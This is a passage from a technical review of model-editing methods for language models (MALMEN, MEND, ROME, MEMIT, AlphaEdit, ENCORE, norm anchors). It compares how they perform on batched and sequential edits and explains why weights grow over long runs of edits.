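MALMEN splits the calculation in two. It first runs the editor without storing intermediate results, applies the combined change, and runs the edited model on the rewordings and unrelated prompts in small batches. This gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the edited weights, which takes up the same amount of memory however many edits there are. A formula then converts it into a gradient for each column of $D$:

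$$\nabla_D L = \nabla_{\tilde{W}} L\,(UU^T + \lambda I)^{-1}U$$

Finally, MALMEN runs the editor again in small batches, this time storing the intermediate results, and uses these gradients to update the editor. This gives the same update as backpropagating through everything at once.

Tan and colleagues also reduced computation by using only the keys at the positions where the model produces the answer. In a test with 8,192 edits to GPT-J, this cut the running time from 7.2 to 4.4 hours and raised efficacy from 94.0% to 99.7%.

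### MALMEN's results

The least-squares step made a large difference even with a moderate number of edits. With 512 simultaneous zsRE edits in GPT-2, adding the changes together gave 52.2% efficacy and 50.7% generalisation. Combining them by least squares raised these to 99.7% and 96.1%, with about the same specificity. Without the $\lambda$ term, training failed completely, because 512 edits provide too few keys to determine every entry of the matrix.

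MALMEN's 8,192 edits to GPT-J scored 99.7% for efficacy, 92.8% for generalisation and 25.1% for specificity. The specificity score counts correct answers to unrelated questions, not unchanged ones, so it depends on how many the model could answer before editing. MALMEN made 16,384 edits in 12.25 hours, including training, while MEMIT took 33.75 hours and its edits were less successful. But MALMEN had trained on questions from the same dataset, whereas MEMIT does not train on edits, so the comparison is most relevant to developers who already have many examples of the kind of edit they want to make.

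MALMEN's mistakes often affect only part of an answer. An edited T5 model answered "Rawurban Noize Records" instead of "Suburban Noize Records" and, on an unrelated question, "Michael/DC" instead of "AC/DC". Like ROME and MEMIT edits, MALMEN edits don't carry over to the reverse of the fact.

Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) got weaker results from MALMEN in *EMSEdit*. With 16,384 zsRE edits at once, MALMEN's efficacy was 46% in GPT-J, 69% in LLaMA-3-8B and 79% in Gemma-2-9B. One reason may be a shortage of training data. Each training step uses as many examples as there are edits in a batch, so larger batches use up the dataset in fewer steps. At 4,096 edits per step, their training data lasted for 39 steps, and MALMEN kept improving until the data ran out. At 16,384 edits per step, the same data would last for about ten steps.

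Their own editor, EMSEdit, gets more out of each example by editing in two steps. It applies one transformed gradient, computes a new gradient from the partly edited model, and transforms that too. This raised efficacy on the same test to between 83% and 97%.

EMSEdit also replaces the locality loss with a penalty on the size of the weight change, because the KL calculation took 29% of the training time for batch editing. This looks risky given what De Cao and colleagues found when they limited the size of the change. On zsRE, EMSEdit's specificity stayed within four points of MALMEN's, but with 8,192 CounterFact edits it was 12 to 21 points lower in all three models. The second editing step probably accounts for some of this drop, since Li and colleagues also saw specificity fall when they added steps to MALMEN.

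## What happens when a learned editor meets edits unlike its training examples?

A learned editor is usually less effective on edits that differ from those in its training set, even if the language model hasn't changed. Retraining the editor on the new kind of edit can fix this, but it can also do serious damage if the new training examples leave out the facts that most need protection.

### What an editor takes from its training set

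MEND rescales gradients using means and variances from its training edits. If one component of the gradient had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01 across those edits, a new edit with a value of 0.1 there would enter the editor network as 10, far outside the usual range. This can happen when the model being edited assigns the new answer a much lower probability than it assigned the training answers, because the gradient grows with the model's error.

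The rewordings in the training set determine how far an edit spreads, and the unrelated prompts determine which outputs it leaves unchanged. For GPT-style models, MEND's rewordings were only shortened passages, so its training never included the same question asked in quite different words.

### From Wikipedia passages to questions

The ROME paper contains the clearest comparison. Meng and colleagues took versions of MEND and KnowledgeEditor for GPT-2 XL that had learned from Wikipedia text, and trained a second version of each on 10,000 zsRE examples with the default settings. They then made 10,000 other zsRE edits, one at a time:

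| Editor | Training edits | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | | 22.2 | 21.3 | 24.2 |
| KnowledgeEditor | Wikipedia | 65.5 | 61.4 | 24.9 |
| KnowledgeEditor | zsRE | 92.4 | 90.0 | 23.8 |
| MEND | Wikipedia | 75.9 | 65.3 | 24.1 |
| MEND | zsRE | 99.4 | 99.3 | 24.1 |
| ROME | None | 99.8 | 88.1 | 24.2 |

The version of MEND trained on Wikipedia failed on about a quarter of the edits, even when given the exact prompt from the edit request. It scored another ten points lower on reworded prompts. Training on zsRE removed nearly all of both losses, and MEND then scored 11 points higher than ROME on reworded prompts. A developer with thousands of examples of the right kind of edit may therefore do better with a learned editor, at least for single edits to questions like these.

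Specificity hardly changed in any row, but this is weak evidence of safety, since zsRE tests it with random questions.

### When retraining makes an editor worse

Meng and colleagues repeated the experiment on CounterFact, which tests specificity on neighbouring subjects, and the result was very different:

| Editor | Training edits | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
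| No edit | | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| KnowledgeEditor | Wikipedia | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 | 52.2 |
| KnowledgeEditor | CounterFact | 99.9 | 95.8 | 6.9 | 18.1 |
| MEND | Wikipedia | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| MEND | CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 | 14.9 |

Retraining raised MEND's generalisation by more than 30 points, but specificity collapsed and the overall score fell below the unedited model's. If the retrained MEND edited a model to move Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow, the model would very probably place the Turkish Red Crescent in Glasgow too.

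The retrained MEND's edits made no useful distinction between the subject they were supposed to change and its neighbours, and the size of the effect shows this more clearly than the success rates do. On paraphrases of the edit, the new object was on average 65.6 percentage points more probable than the old one. On prompts about neighbouring subjects, where the old object was still correct, the new object was 69.9 points more probable.

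The likely reason is that MEND's unrelated prompts are normally random, so training doesn't require this distinction. A rewording shares both subject and relation with the edit, while a random prompt usually shares neither. An edit that produces "Glasgow" after any question about a headquarters therefore does well on both of MEND's training losses. Even unrelated prompts drawn from CounterFact would seldom expose the problem, because the dataset has about 34 relations and a random record has roughly a 3% chance of sharing the edit's relation.

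The ROME paper's appendix is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it. It gives the size of the training set and reports default settings, but doesn't specify which prompts served as the unrelated ones. KnowledgeEditor failed in a similar way, which supports the explanation because that editor has a quite different network but trained on the same data. It would also be surprising if MEND had trained on CounterFact's neighbouring subjects and still changed almost all of them, since the locality loss would have penalised those changes.

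In ordinary fine-tuning, however, random facts can evidently protect neighbouring subjects. In *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, Gangadhar and Stratos (2024) trained GPT-J on 10,000 CounterFact edits at once. When they added 20 random facts per edit that the model should keep, specificity on neighbouring subjects rose from 38.0 to 72.0. But this run used 200,000 random facts, or about 6,000 for each relation, and all of them shaped the same weight change, whereas MEND computes each change from the gradient of the edit alone.

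Gangadhar and Stratos found that replacing the random facts with the 15 most similar ones helped for single edits to GPT-2 XL. Specificity was 69.0 with the similar facts, compared with 40.4 for plain fine-tuning. This suggests that the choice of protected facts matters more when there are few of them. The obvious next experiment is to retrain MEND on CounterFact with neighbouring subjects among its unrelated prompts.

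### New subjects and relations

An edit can also have a familiar format but mention unfamiliar things. Liu and colleagues tested this with PropMEND, the version of MEND that trains on questions about an edit's consequences. Besides their main test set of questions about invented people and companies, they made one with real-world entities that were absent from the editor's training, one with relations that were absent, and one where both were new. The table shows the percentage of questions that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answered correctly:

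| | All familiar | New entities | New relations | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 8.0 | 6.8 | 10.5 | 9.1 |
| MEMIT | 16.0 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 9.6 |
| PropMEND | 64.0 | 34.7 | 33.3 | 17.7 |
| PropMEND, scaled up | 98.5 | 42.2 | 42.9 | 17.8 |
| Fact placed in the prompt | 63.1 | 59.4 | 58.6 | 51.9 |

PropMEND lost almost half its accuracy when either the entities or the relations were new, and nearly three quarters when both were. Accuracy fell much less when the fact was in the prompt, so the questions were only a little harder. PropMEND still did better than MEMIT on every test set, though by only eight points on the hardest.

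The scaled-up editor had 3.4 billion parameters instead of 163 million, and 30,000 training examples instead of 4,000. It was almost perfect on familiar material but no better than the small editor on entirely new material. One possible reason is that the whole dataset uses only 189 real-world entities and 38 relations, so additional examples mostly recombine them. An editor might generalise better if its training set were more varied, not just larger.

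The edits also did more damage outside the training distribution. Liu and colleagues checked whether the edited model could still answer simple questions such as "What is the currency of the U.S.?" For familiar entities and relations, accuracy rose slightly after an edit, from 91.2% to 93.6%. For new entities it fell from 89.9% to 83.0%.

Improvements on familiar edits also don't reliably carry over to unfamiliar ones. In a version of PropMEND that edited fewer layers, computing the gradient from the whole statement rather than just the answer raised accuracy on familiar questions from 42.5% to 56.7%. When both the entities and the relations were new, the same change barely affected accuracy, which went from 14.7% to 14.0%.

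芝, 磯沼 and colleagues (2026), in *言語モデルにおける知識の連鎖的編集を促すメタ学習手法* (roughly, "A meta-learning method that encourages chained knowledge edits in language models"), used the same dataset but, much like Sinitsin and colleagues, trained the language model instead of a separate editor. For each new fact, their method takes ten gradient steps on the fact alone, then adjusts the model's starting weights so that the same steps will also lead to the right answer to a related question.

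When the researchers trained the MLPs in every layer of Llama-3-8B, the model correctly answered 71.6% of familiar questions but only 6.3% of those with new entities and relations. Training only the ninth layer raised accuracy on the new questions to 47.1%, compared with 17.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that training all the layers overfits the model to the training data. The 47.1% is probably somewhat high, because they picked the ninth layer for its results on these same questions. It also isn't directly comparable to PropMEND's 17.7%, which comes from a much smaller model and a different scoring method.

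The next test used MQuAKE, a separate dataset whose questions need two to four steps of reasoning and sometimes depend on several edits. The meta-trained model answered 49.2% of them correctly. On the 213 questions with the same form as the training data, where the edit supplies the first of two steps, it answered 73.2% correctly. Some of this gap comes from the difficulty of the other questions, since ordinary fine-tuning also did better on the 213. But meta-training added 37 points to fine-tuning's accuracy on those 213 questions and only 21 points on MQuAKE as a whole.

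### Tests across datasets

Few studies train an editor on one dataset and test it on another, even though developers who download a ready-made editor use it on data it wasn't trained on. In one that does, Liu and colleagues compared two versions of MEND on RippleEdit, a dataset of edits and related questions. One was standard MEND trained on zsRE, and the other was trained on RippleEdit and changed lower layers of the model. On questions whose answer appeared in the edit itself, the two versions scored 64.5% and 63.5%, respectively. On questions that needed further reasoning, both scored 8.2%, slightly below the unedited model. Training on RippleEdit's edits made no difference on these questions, presumably because both versions still trained on rewordings of the edits rather than on their consequences.

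On Liu and colleagues' own dataset, the retrained version was worse. The model's accuracy on simple questions about familiar entities was 87.1% after edits with the zsRE version and 58.3% with the retrained one. This gap looks like the CounterFact result, but the change of layers could also have caused it.

A broader training set might make an editor more robust. *InstructEdit* (2024) trains a MEND-style editor jointly on CounterFact, ConvSent (sentiment edits), and a set of recent facts, and holds out zsRE for testing. It places an instruction describing the task before each input, which should help the editor distinguish the kinds of edit.

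### More edits at once

The number of simultaneous edits can also differ from training. Mitchell and colleagues trained versions of MEND for several batch sizes and tested each one at the size it had trained on. The model was BART-base, which has 139 million parameters, and the edits came from zsRE:

| Edits in the batch | Edit success | Loss of accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 0.2 points |
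| 5 | 97% | 0.5 points |
| 25 | 89% | 1.1 points |
| 75 | 78% | 1.1 points |
| 125 | 67% | 1.2 points |

(The paper's text gives 96% for 25 edits, but its table gives 89%.) Training and testing matched in every row, so a shift didn't cause this decline. It shows how much harder it becomes to combine more edits by adding up their weight changes. Editable training's success rate fell much faster, to only 11% at 125 edits.

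The MEMIT paper reports far worse results for MEND. On CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEND worked well for one edit, had declined sharply by six, and lost all its efficacy before 1,000. With 10,000 edits, it left the model almost unchanged. On zsRE, 10,000 edits lowered accuracy on the edited questions from 26.4% to 19.4%.

It is tempting to put this down to the batch size alone, because Meng and colleagues reused the GPT-J editor from the ROME paper, which had tested single edits. But the two experiments also differ in other ways:

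| | MEND paper | MEMIT paper |
|---|---|---|
| Model | BART-base, 139 million parameters | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters |
| Editor | Trained separately for each batch size | Reused from single-edit experiments |
| Combining edits | Computes each edit's change separately, then adds | Accumulates the gradients, then passes them through the editor together |
| Main dataset | zsRE | CounterFact |
| An edit succeeds if | the new answer is the most probable | the new answer is more probable than the old one |

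The MEMIT paper uses the easier measure of success, so the measure can't explain why MEND did worse there.

Meng and colleagues call the lack of any effect at 10,000 edits curious and don't explain it. The way the editor rescales gradients may be the cause. If the loss was averaged over all the edits, each fact's gradient would be 10,000 times smaller than for a single edit. Once these gradients were rescaled with the training statistics, the parts of the input that encode the desired changes would be almost identical for every fact, so the editor would have little information about what each edit should do.

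The MALMEN paper didn't use the original MEND for large batches, partly because MEND was designed mainly for single edits and partly because it needed too much memory. With training for the right batch size, adding up the changes still gave 52% efficacy for 512 edits to GPT-2. Compared with this, a sharp decline by six edits suggests that the mismatch between training and test batch sizes matters. Measuring its effect properly would require training an editor at one batch size and testing it at another, with the same model and data.

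### What locate-then-edit methods assume

ROME and MEMIT don't train on example edits, so they don't depend on new edits resembling a training set. This helps when a correction is urgent. Gu and colleagues criticize learned editors for needing training data and say that they "often generalize poorly". But locate-then-edit methods still assume that the edit fits a triple with a known subject, that the developer has chosen suitable layers and settings, and that the key statistics represent the text that the model should go on handling as before.

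Knowing the subject gives ROME and MEMIT a considerable advantage over MEND on CounterFact. Gangadhar and Stratos point out that an editor with this information can avoid changing anything when the subject is absent. When they added protected facts to SWEA⊕OS, another editor that relies on the subject, its specificity rose only from 79.0 to 79.4, apparently because knowing the subject had already made the extra facts unnecessary.

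CounterFact's specificity prompts are all about other subjects, which is where a subject key helps most. RippleEdit's questions cover other facts about the edited subject. An unedited one-billion-parameter Llama model correctly answered 27.7% of the questions whose answers didn't appear in the edit. Accuracy fell to 24.5% after a MEMIT edit and 23.6% after a standard MEND edit, so the difference between the two families nearly disappeared.

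The choice of text for the key statistics seems to have a less predictable effect. MEMIT normally uses Wikipedia, and Liu and colleagues tried replacing it with text from the dataset that supplied the edits. On RippleEdit, this raised accuracy from 17.0% to 22.5% on questions whose answer appeared in the edit. On their own dataset, it lowered accuracy on familiar questions from 16.0% to 11.6%. Text that resembles the edits needn't help, because the statistics are meant to protect ordinary text, and with such text MEMIT will also penalize changes in the directions that the edits need.

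The settings also differ from model to model:

| MEMIT setting | GPT-J | GPT-NeoX |
|---|---|---|
| Edited layers | 3 to 8 | 6 to 10 |
| Weight on old memories, $\lambda$ | 15,000 | 20,000 |
| Largest change to the hidden state, relative to its length | 3/4 | 3/10 |

A developer who adopts a new model has to find such values again, although this takes much less data than training an editor.

### Free-form text

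Learned editors have simpler input requirements than locate-then-edit methods, because any text with a target continuation produces a gradient they can use. In MEND's original test on Wikipedia passages, the unedited models would have produced the target continuation less than 1% of the time. In distilGPT-2, MEND succeeded on 86% of these edits, compared with 29% for fine-tuning and 25% for KnowledgeEditor. But MEND had trained on edits of the same kind, so these results don't show how it would handle other kinds, such as a correction to a legal document.

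ROME and MEMIT can't use such a passage directly. To insert a short story about where an invented person was born, worked and retired, Liu and colleagues had to split it into three separate facts for MEMIT. They did the same for standard MEND, which takes a prompt and an answer. PropMEND can use the whole story.

Some edits don't contain a fact. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) tested editors on ConvSent, where the aim is to change the sentiment a model expresses. On Llama-3-8B, MEMIT scored 58.7 after 1,000 edits and 43.1 after 10,000, and AlphaEdit fell from 76.1 to 53.1. The paper's own method, which uses chain-of-thought reasoning, fell only from 87.3 to 85.2. Locate-then-edit methods can evidently make some edits of this kind, but they become much less reliable as the number of edits grows.

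*HoReN* (2026), which proposes an editor based on memory retrieval, reports a similar weakness on WikiBigEdit, a dataset whose edits often lack a clear subject, relation and object. After 500 to 3,000 edits to Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaEdit's specificity was between 17% and 27%, compared with 63% to 68% for HoReN. The unclear structure may not be the only cause, because WikiBigEdit's specificity questions share subjects and relations with the edits, which also makes them harder than CounterFact's.

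Most of these tests require answers of only a few words, but Liu and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that PropMEND tended to make the model's writing worse when a question called for a long answer.

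## Why do locate-then-edit methods break down over long sequences of edits?

Methods such as MEMIT keep no record of the keys they have edited, so each new edit can partly undo earlier ones. They also compute each new target on a model that earlier edits have changed, which can make the weight changes grow until the edited layers' outputs overwhelm those of the other layers. Newer methods address one or both problems, and some still work after more than 10,000 edits.

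In November 2026, Liu, Liu and colleagues made 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When they applied the edits one at a time, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed within about 2,000 edits. The edit success rate dropped sharply, as did the model's accuracy at classifying sentences as positive or negative, a test of its general ability. When they applied all 10,000 edits as one batch, the edits worked and the model kept its general ability. The layers evidently have room for 10,000 new facts, so the failure comes from adding them one after another.

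ROME scored close to chance after 10,000 edits in the MEMIT paper's test, but it fails well before that. *MetaKE* reports that 2,000 ROME edits left GPT-J with an efficacy of 52%, while MEMIT scored 98% with the same number of edits in batches of 100.

### A fault in ROME's code

A single ROME edit could sometimes wreck a model. *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) traced these failures to a simpler cause, an inconsistency in the original code. ROME's formula uses the same key $k$ in several places, but the code used the key averaged over random prefixes in some of them and the key from the plain prompt in others.

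ROME's update formula divides by $k^TC^{-1}k$, which is always positive when both $k$'s are the same key. If they are different keys, the denominator can come close to zero, which makes the weight change enormous. The corrected version, R-ROME, uses one key throughout, and the sudden collapses disappeared in the reported long runs of edits. MEMIT's formula has no such denominator, so this does not explain its failures.

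### How a second edit undoes the first

Two edits to a tiny layer show the problem. The layer has two inputs and one output, so its matrix is a single row. This row starts at $W_0 = (0, 0)$, and $C_0$ is the identity matrix. The first edit should make the layer return 1 for the key $k_1 = (1, 0)$, and the second should make it return 0 for $k_2 = (1, 1)$.

MEMIT's formula changes the weights to $W_1 = (1/2, 0)$ for the first edit. The layer now returns 1/2 for $k_1$, because soft insertion covers only part of the gap. It also returns 1/2 for $k_2$, which returned the correct value of 0 before. The second edit therefore has to repair a side effect of the first:

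$$W_2 = \left(\tfrac12,\ 0\right) - \tfrac12\left(\tfrac13,\ \tfrac13\right) = \left(\tfrac13,\ -\tfrac16\right)$$

The output for $k_2$ falls to 1/6, which is close to its target, but the output for $k_1$ falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The second calculation includes $C_0$ and $k_2$ but not $k_1$, so it does not preserve the first edit.

Solving for both edits at once gives

$$W = (1,\ 0)\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \left(\tfrac25,\ -\tfrac15\right)$$

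This returns 2/5 for $k_1$ and 1/5 for $k_2$, keeping more of the first edit and slightly less of the second. The total squared error that MEMIT minimises is 0.600 for the joint solution and 0.611 for the sequence. The difference is tiny after two edits, but in a long sequence every edit starts from the errors and side effects of all the edits before it.

### AlphaEdit's projection and memory

AlphaEdit adds two kinds of protection to MEMIT. The first is a projection matrix $P$, which removes from each weight change any part that would affect ordinary keys. Suppose all ordinary keys were multiples of $(1, 0)$. AlphaEdit could then change only the second weight. It could still edit a fact with key $(1, 1)$, but not one with key $(1, 0)$. Real keys have thousands of entries (14,336 in Llama-3-8B), which leaves many directions that ordinary text hardly uses.

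The second protection is a record of the keys from earlier edits, $K_p$. For new keys $K$ and gaps $R$, the weight change is

$$\Delta = R\,K^TP\,(K_pK_p^TP + KK^TP + I)^{-1}$$

The matrix in brackets is larger along directions that earlier edits used more often, so the new edit changes the weights less along those directions. AlphaEdit stores only the sum $K_pK_p^T$, so its record of earlier edits stays the same size as edits accumulate.

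*MetaKE* tested AlphaEdit and MEMIT on Llama-3-8B after 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. AlphaEdit scored 99% for efficacy, 86% for generalisation and 77% for specificity, while MEMIT scored 66%, 64% and 51%.

AlphaEdit seems to withstand long sequences of edits mostly because it keeps a record of earlier keys. Liu, Liu and colleagues tested MEMIT, AlphaEdit and EMMET, the batch version of ROME, with and without this record. The versions without it typically degraded within a few hundred edits, while those with it usually lasted for thousands. In one run, MEMIT with a record worked until around 6,000 edits, when the model's weights suddenly grew and both the edits and the model's general ability collapsed.

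Trimming each weight change after computing it helps much less. RECT, for example, sets the smallest entries of the change to zero. Liu, Liu and colleagues applied RECT and three similar methods to AlphaEdit without its record and gained at most a few hundred edits.

AlphaEdit's projection also has a weakness when the method edits several layers, because it computes $P$ from the unedited model's keys. Changes in layer 4 alter the inputs of layers 5 to 8, so the keys that ordinary text produces in those layers gradually move away from the ones that $P$ protects.

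### An update that matches the batch solution

If a batch of edits works and a sequence doesn't, the obvious remedy is a sequential update that always gives the batch result. Liu, Liu and colleagues derived one. Let $A_j = C_0 + \sum_{i \le j} k_ik_i^T$ combine the ordinary keys with all the edited keys so far. Each new edit then changes the weights as follows:

$$W_{j+1} = W_j + (v_{j+1} - W_jk_{j+1})\,k_{j+1}^T A_{j+1}^{-1}$$

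A short calculation shows why this works. The joint solution for the first $j$ edits satisfies the normal equation

$$W_jA_j = W_0C_0 + \sum_{i \le j} v_ik_i^T$$

Adding an edit with key $k$ and value $v$ adds $vk^T$ to the right-hand side and $kk^T$ to $A_j$. Therefore

$$W_{j+1}A_{j+1} = W_jA_j + vk^T = W_jA_{j+1} + (v - W_jk)k^T$$

and multiplying by $A_{j+1}^{-1}$ gives the update. In the two-edit example, $k_2^TA_2^{-1} = (1/5, 2/5)$, so

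$$W_2 = \left(\tfrac12,\ 0\right) + \left(0 - \tfrac12\right)\left(\tfrac15,\ \tfrac25\right) = \left(\tfrac25,\ -\tfrac15\right)$$

This is exactly the joint solution.

The batch-equivalent update is identical to MEMIT with a record of earlier keys if both use the same fixed keys and targets and measure the gap $v - Wk$ on the current weights. The important difference is that MEMIT and AlphaEdit normally search for each target on the already edited model, while the batch-equivalent method computes keys and targets on the original model, as a batch editor would.

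The results are much more stable. With the batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit, Llama-3-8B-Instruct still had an efficacy of 92.5% and a generalisation score of 71.4% after 10,000 single CounterFact edits. The batch-equivalent version of MEMIT gave these results on Qwen3-8B:

| CounterFact edits | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 72.5 |
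| 5,000 | 95.7 | 51.6 | 9.9 | 72.5 |
| 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 70.5 |

These scores count only the model's most probable answer, so they are lower than the usual CounterFact scores. We would expect the same slow decline from a batch editor, since more facts have to share the same matrix.

### What exact equivalence costs

The fastest version of the method is also the least accurate. It updates $A^{-1}$ directly with the Sherman–Morrison formula, which avoids inverting a large matrix after every edit. It made 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in 9 hours, compared with 16 hours for ordinary MEMIT. But rounding errors build up, and on Qwen3-8B its efficacy after 10,000 edits was 81.2%, ten points below the batch result.

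Inverting the matrix again at every step raised efficacy to 88.2%. Also rebuilding the weights from the original matrix at every step gave the same scores as the batch, with efficacy at 91.3%. Inverting the matrices for five layers takes about 3 seconds per edit, so a developer who wants the exact result loses most of the time saved. The fast version needs a modest amount of extra memory. Besides the matrix $A$, which other editors need in some form, it stores a copy of each edited matrix in its original form, about 1 GB in total for five layers of Llama-3-8B.

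The equivalence also holds only if the editor treats each layer as a separate problem. MEMIT doesn't, because it remeasures the remaining gap after changing each layer. Liu, Liu and colleagues tried their update with MEMIT's procedure on Qwen3-8B. With targets from the original model, efficacy after 10,000 CounterFact edits was 89.7%, compared with 92.1% for the batch. With fresh targets from the current model, it was 93.8%, and on zsRE it was 98.3%, seven points above the batch, so matching the batch exactly is not always the best choice.

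Facts that change more than once cause another problem. If the prime minister changes twice, the joint solution gives the outdated edit and the new one equal weight, and the layer returns a compromise between them. To avoid this, the developer would first have to subtract the old edit's contribution from the stored sums. This is simple algebra, but it requires having kept the old key and value.

### The same idea for images and text

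*Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar recursion for models that take both images and text. In its test of ten consecutive MEND edits to one such model, BLIP2-OPT, the later edits kept changing the same small set of weights in similar directions. A second problem is that the internal vectors for images vary much more than those for text, so statistics pooled over both mostly protect the directions that images use.

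Their editor, M-ORE, keeps separate statistics for the text layers and for the part that feeds image information into them. It writes the weight change as $\Delta W = BA$, where $A$ is a fixed matrix with a small number of perpendicular rows, and only $B$ changes. For each edit it takes a gradient step

$$\Delta B = -\eta\,G\,(I + S)^{-1}$$

Here $G$ is the gradient, $\eta$ is the step size, and $S$ measures how strongly earlier edits used each of the few directions in $A$. If $S$ is 99 in one direction and has no overlap with the others, a new edit can move only a hundredth as far in that direction as it would without $S$.

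$S$ is small and fixed in size, so the resources needed per edit don't grow. Li and colleagues report that M-ORE edits more reliably and with fewer side effects than earlier editors. M-ORE computes each gradient from the current model, so it doesn't solve for all the edits together as the batch-equivalent update does.

### Growing weights

Keeping a record of earlier keys delays failure but often doesn't prevent it, and the remaining problem is visible in the weights. Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, made 2,000 edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with ROME, MEMIT, MEND and PMET. They measured the Frobenius norm of the edited matrices, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This norm rose with every method, while the rest of the model stayed the same.

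Growth in the norms of a model's weights isn't necessarily harmful. Llama-2-7B's norms also rose during ordinary fine-tuning and during further training on 20 billion tokens of code, without hurting the model. Gupta, Fang and colleagues think this is because all the matrices grew together, whereas an editor enlarges only a few of them.

In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) measured the resulting imbalance in Llama-3-8B after 10,000 edits in batches of 100. With MEMIT, the norms of the edited matrices grew to more than ten times their original size, and with AlphaEdit they doubled. They also added up the lengths of the vectors that all the attention and MLP layers contribute to the hidden state. The MLP in layer 8 originally accounted for 1% of this total. Its share rose to 7% with AlphaEdit and almost 40% with MEMIT.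 With MEMIT, the five edited layers together accounted for 85%.

A longer output vector from an edited layer helps the edits at first, because it has more influence on the final answer and can override the old fact. But if one layer's contribution keeps growing, the hidden state ends up pointing almost entirely in its direction. The model then can't make proper use of its other layers' contributions, even for tasks unrelated to the edits.

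The later layers also receive inputs unlike those they were trained on. Gupta, Fang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify which of two layers in the unedited GPT-2 XL had produced a hidden state, and the classifiers were almost always right. After 2,000 ROME edits, they often misclassified hidden states from just after the edited layer as coming from a different layer.

### Stopping the search early

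The search for a target value contributes to the damage, because it usually continues long after the new object has become the model's first choice. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues compared the average probability of facts that the models already knew with that of edited facts:

| Model | Known facts | MEMIT edits | AlphaEdit edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
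| Llama-3-8B | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

Their remedy is to stop the search as soon as the new object is the most probable continuation after every random prefix. In Llama-3-8B, this raised AlphaEdit's overall CounterFact score after 10,000 edits from 61.9 to 72.8 and MEMIT's from 50.1 to 57.2. It also cut MEMIT's time per edit from 8.7 to 3.3 seconds. But in GPT-2 XL, MEMIT's score fell slightly, from 74.2 to 73.7.

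They combined early stopping with a limit on the weights and called the result ENCORE. The limit adds a penalty $\lambda_n\|\hat W - W_0\|^2$ to MEMIT's objective, so the formula becomes

$$\Delta = R\,K^T(C_0 + KK^T + \lambda_n I)^{-1}$$

In the two-edit example, setting $\lambda_n = 1$ would reduce the first change from $(1/2, 0)$ to $(1/3, 0)$. This weakens each edit but also reduces the side effect that the next edit has to correct.

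After 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, ENCORE scored 73.7 overall, and the model did about as well on six general tests as it had before editing. In GPT-2 XL, ENCORE scored only 0.4 points higher than plain MEMIT.

In these experiments, limiting the norms preserved the models' abilities, which is better evidence that large weights cause damage than the rising norms alone. But in a later test by other researchers, which applied edits one at a time from a dataset of real changes to Wikidata, ENCORE collapsed after about 25,000 edits.

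### A feedback loop, and an anchor to stop it

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, ran that test and have an explanation for the growth. They consider exact insertion, as in ROME, with $C$ equal to the identity. Such an edit replaces the part of the matrix that acts on the key $k$ and leaves the perpendicular part alone. By Pythagoras's theorem,

$$\|W_n\|^2 = \|W_{n-1}\|^2 + \frac{\|v_{new}\|^2 - \|v_{old}\|^2}{\|k\|^2}$$

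where $v_{old} = W_{n-1}k$ is the value that the layer returned before the edit. The matrix grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one.

In measurements from long MEMIT runs, the squared lengths of both the old and the new values rose roughly in proportion to $\|W\|^2$, and the new ones rose faster. A larger matrix therefore leads to longer new values, and writing these in makes the matrix even larger. For example, if each edit increased the squared norm by 0.5%, the squared norm would double about every 139 edits.

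Their remedy, norm-anchor scaling, gives every target the same length $\tau$ and keeps its direction:

$$v_{new} \leftarrow \tau\,\frac{v_{new}}{\|v_{new}\|}$$

$\tau$ is the root-mean-square length of the targets from 1,000 trial edits to the original model. If the matrix becomes so large that $v_{old}$ is longer than $\tau$, the next edit shrinks it. The scaling adds almost no time to each edit.

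Liu, Zhu and colleagues applied single CounterFact edits until the overall score fell to 60 or less:

| Editor | Llama-3-8B | With anchor | GPT-J | With anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 400 | 1,500 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| RECT | 400 | 1,400 | 2,800 | 4,800 |
| AlphaEdit | 4,000 | none in 20,877 | 17,000 | none in 20,877 |

The anchor doesn't seem to work merely by weakening each edit. When 1,000 edits were each applied separately to the original Llama-3-8B, it slightly raised the overall scores of both MEMIT and AlphaEdit. The exact length mattered little. When Liu, Zhu and colleagues varied $\tau$ from 4.6 to 6.0, the score after 4,000 edits stayed between 83 and 84.

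But MEMIT with an anchor still failed after 1,500 edits in Llama-3-8B, so growing weights can't be the whole explanation. The anchor limits the length of each target but doesn't protect the keys of earlier edits. AlphaEdit protects those keys, and combining it with the anchor lasted far longer than using either alone.

Even this combination did a lot of damage to neighbouring facts. After all 20,877 edits, Llama-3-8B had an efficacy of 98%, but its specificity had fallen from 90% before editing to 60%.

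### How fast can the weights grow?

The two 2026 theories seem to disagree. Liu, Zhu and colleagues derive exponential growth of the norm, while Liu, Liu and colleagues prove that it can be at most linear, logarithmic or constant, depending on the method:

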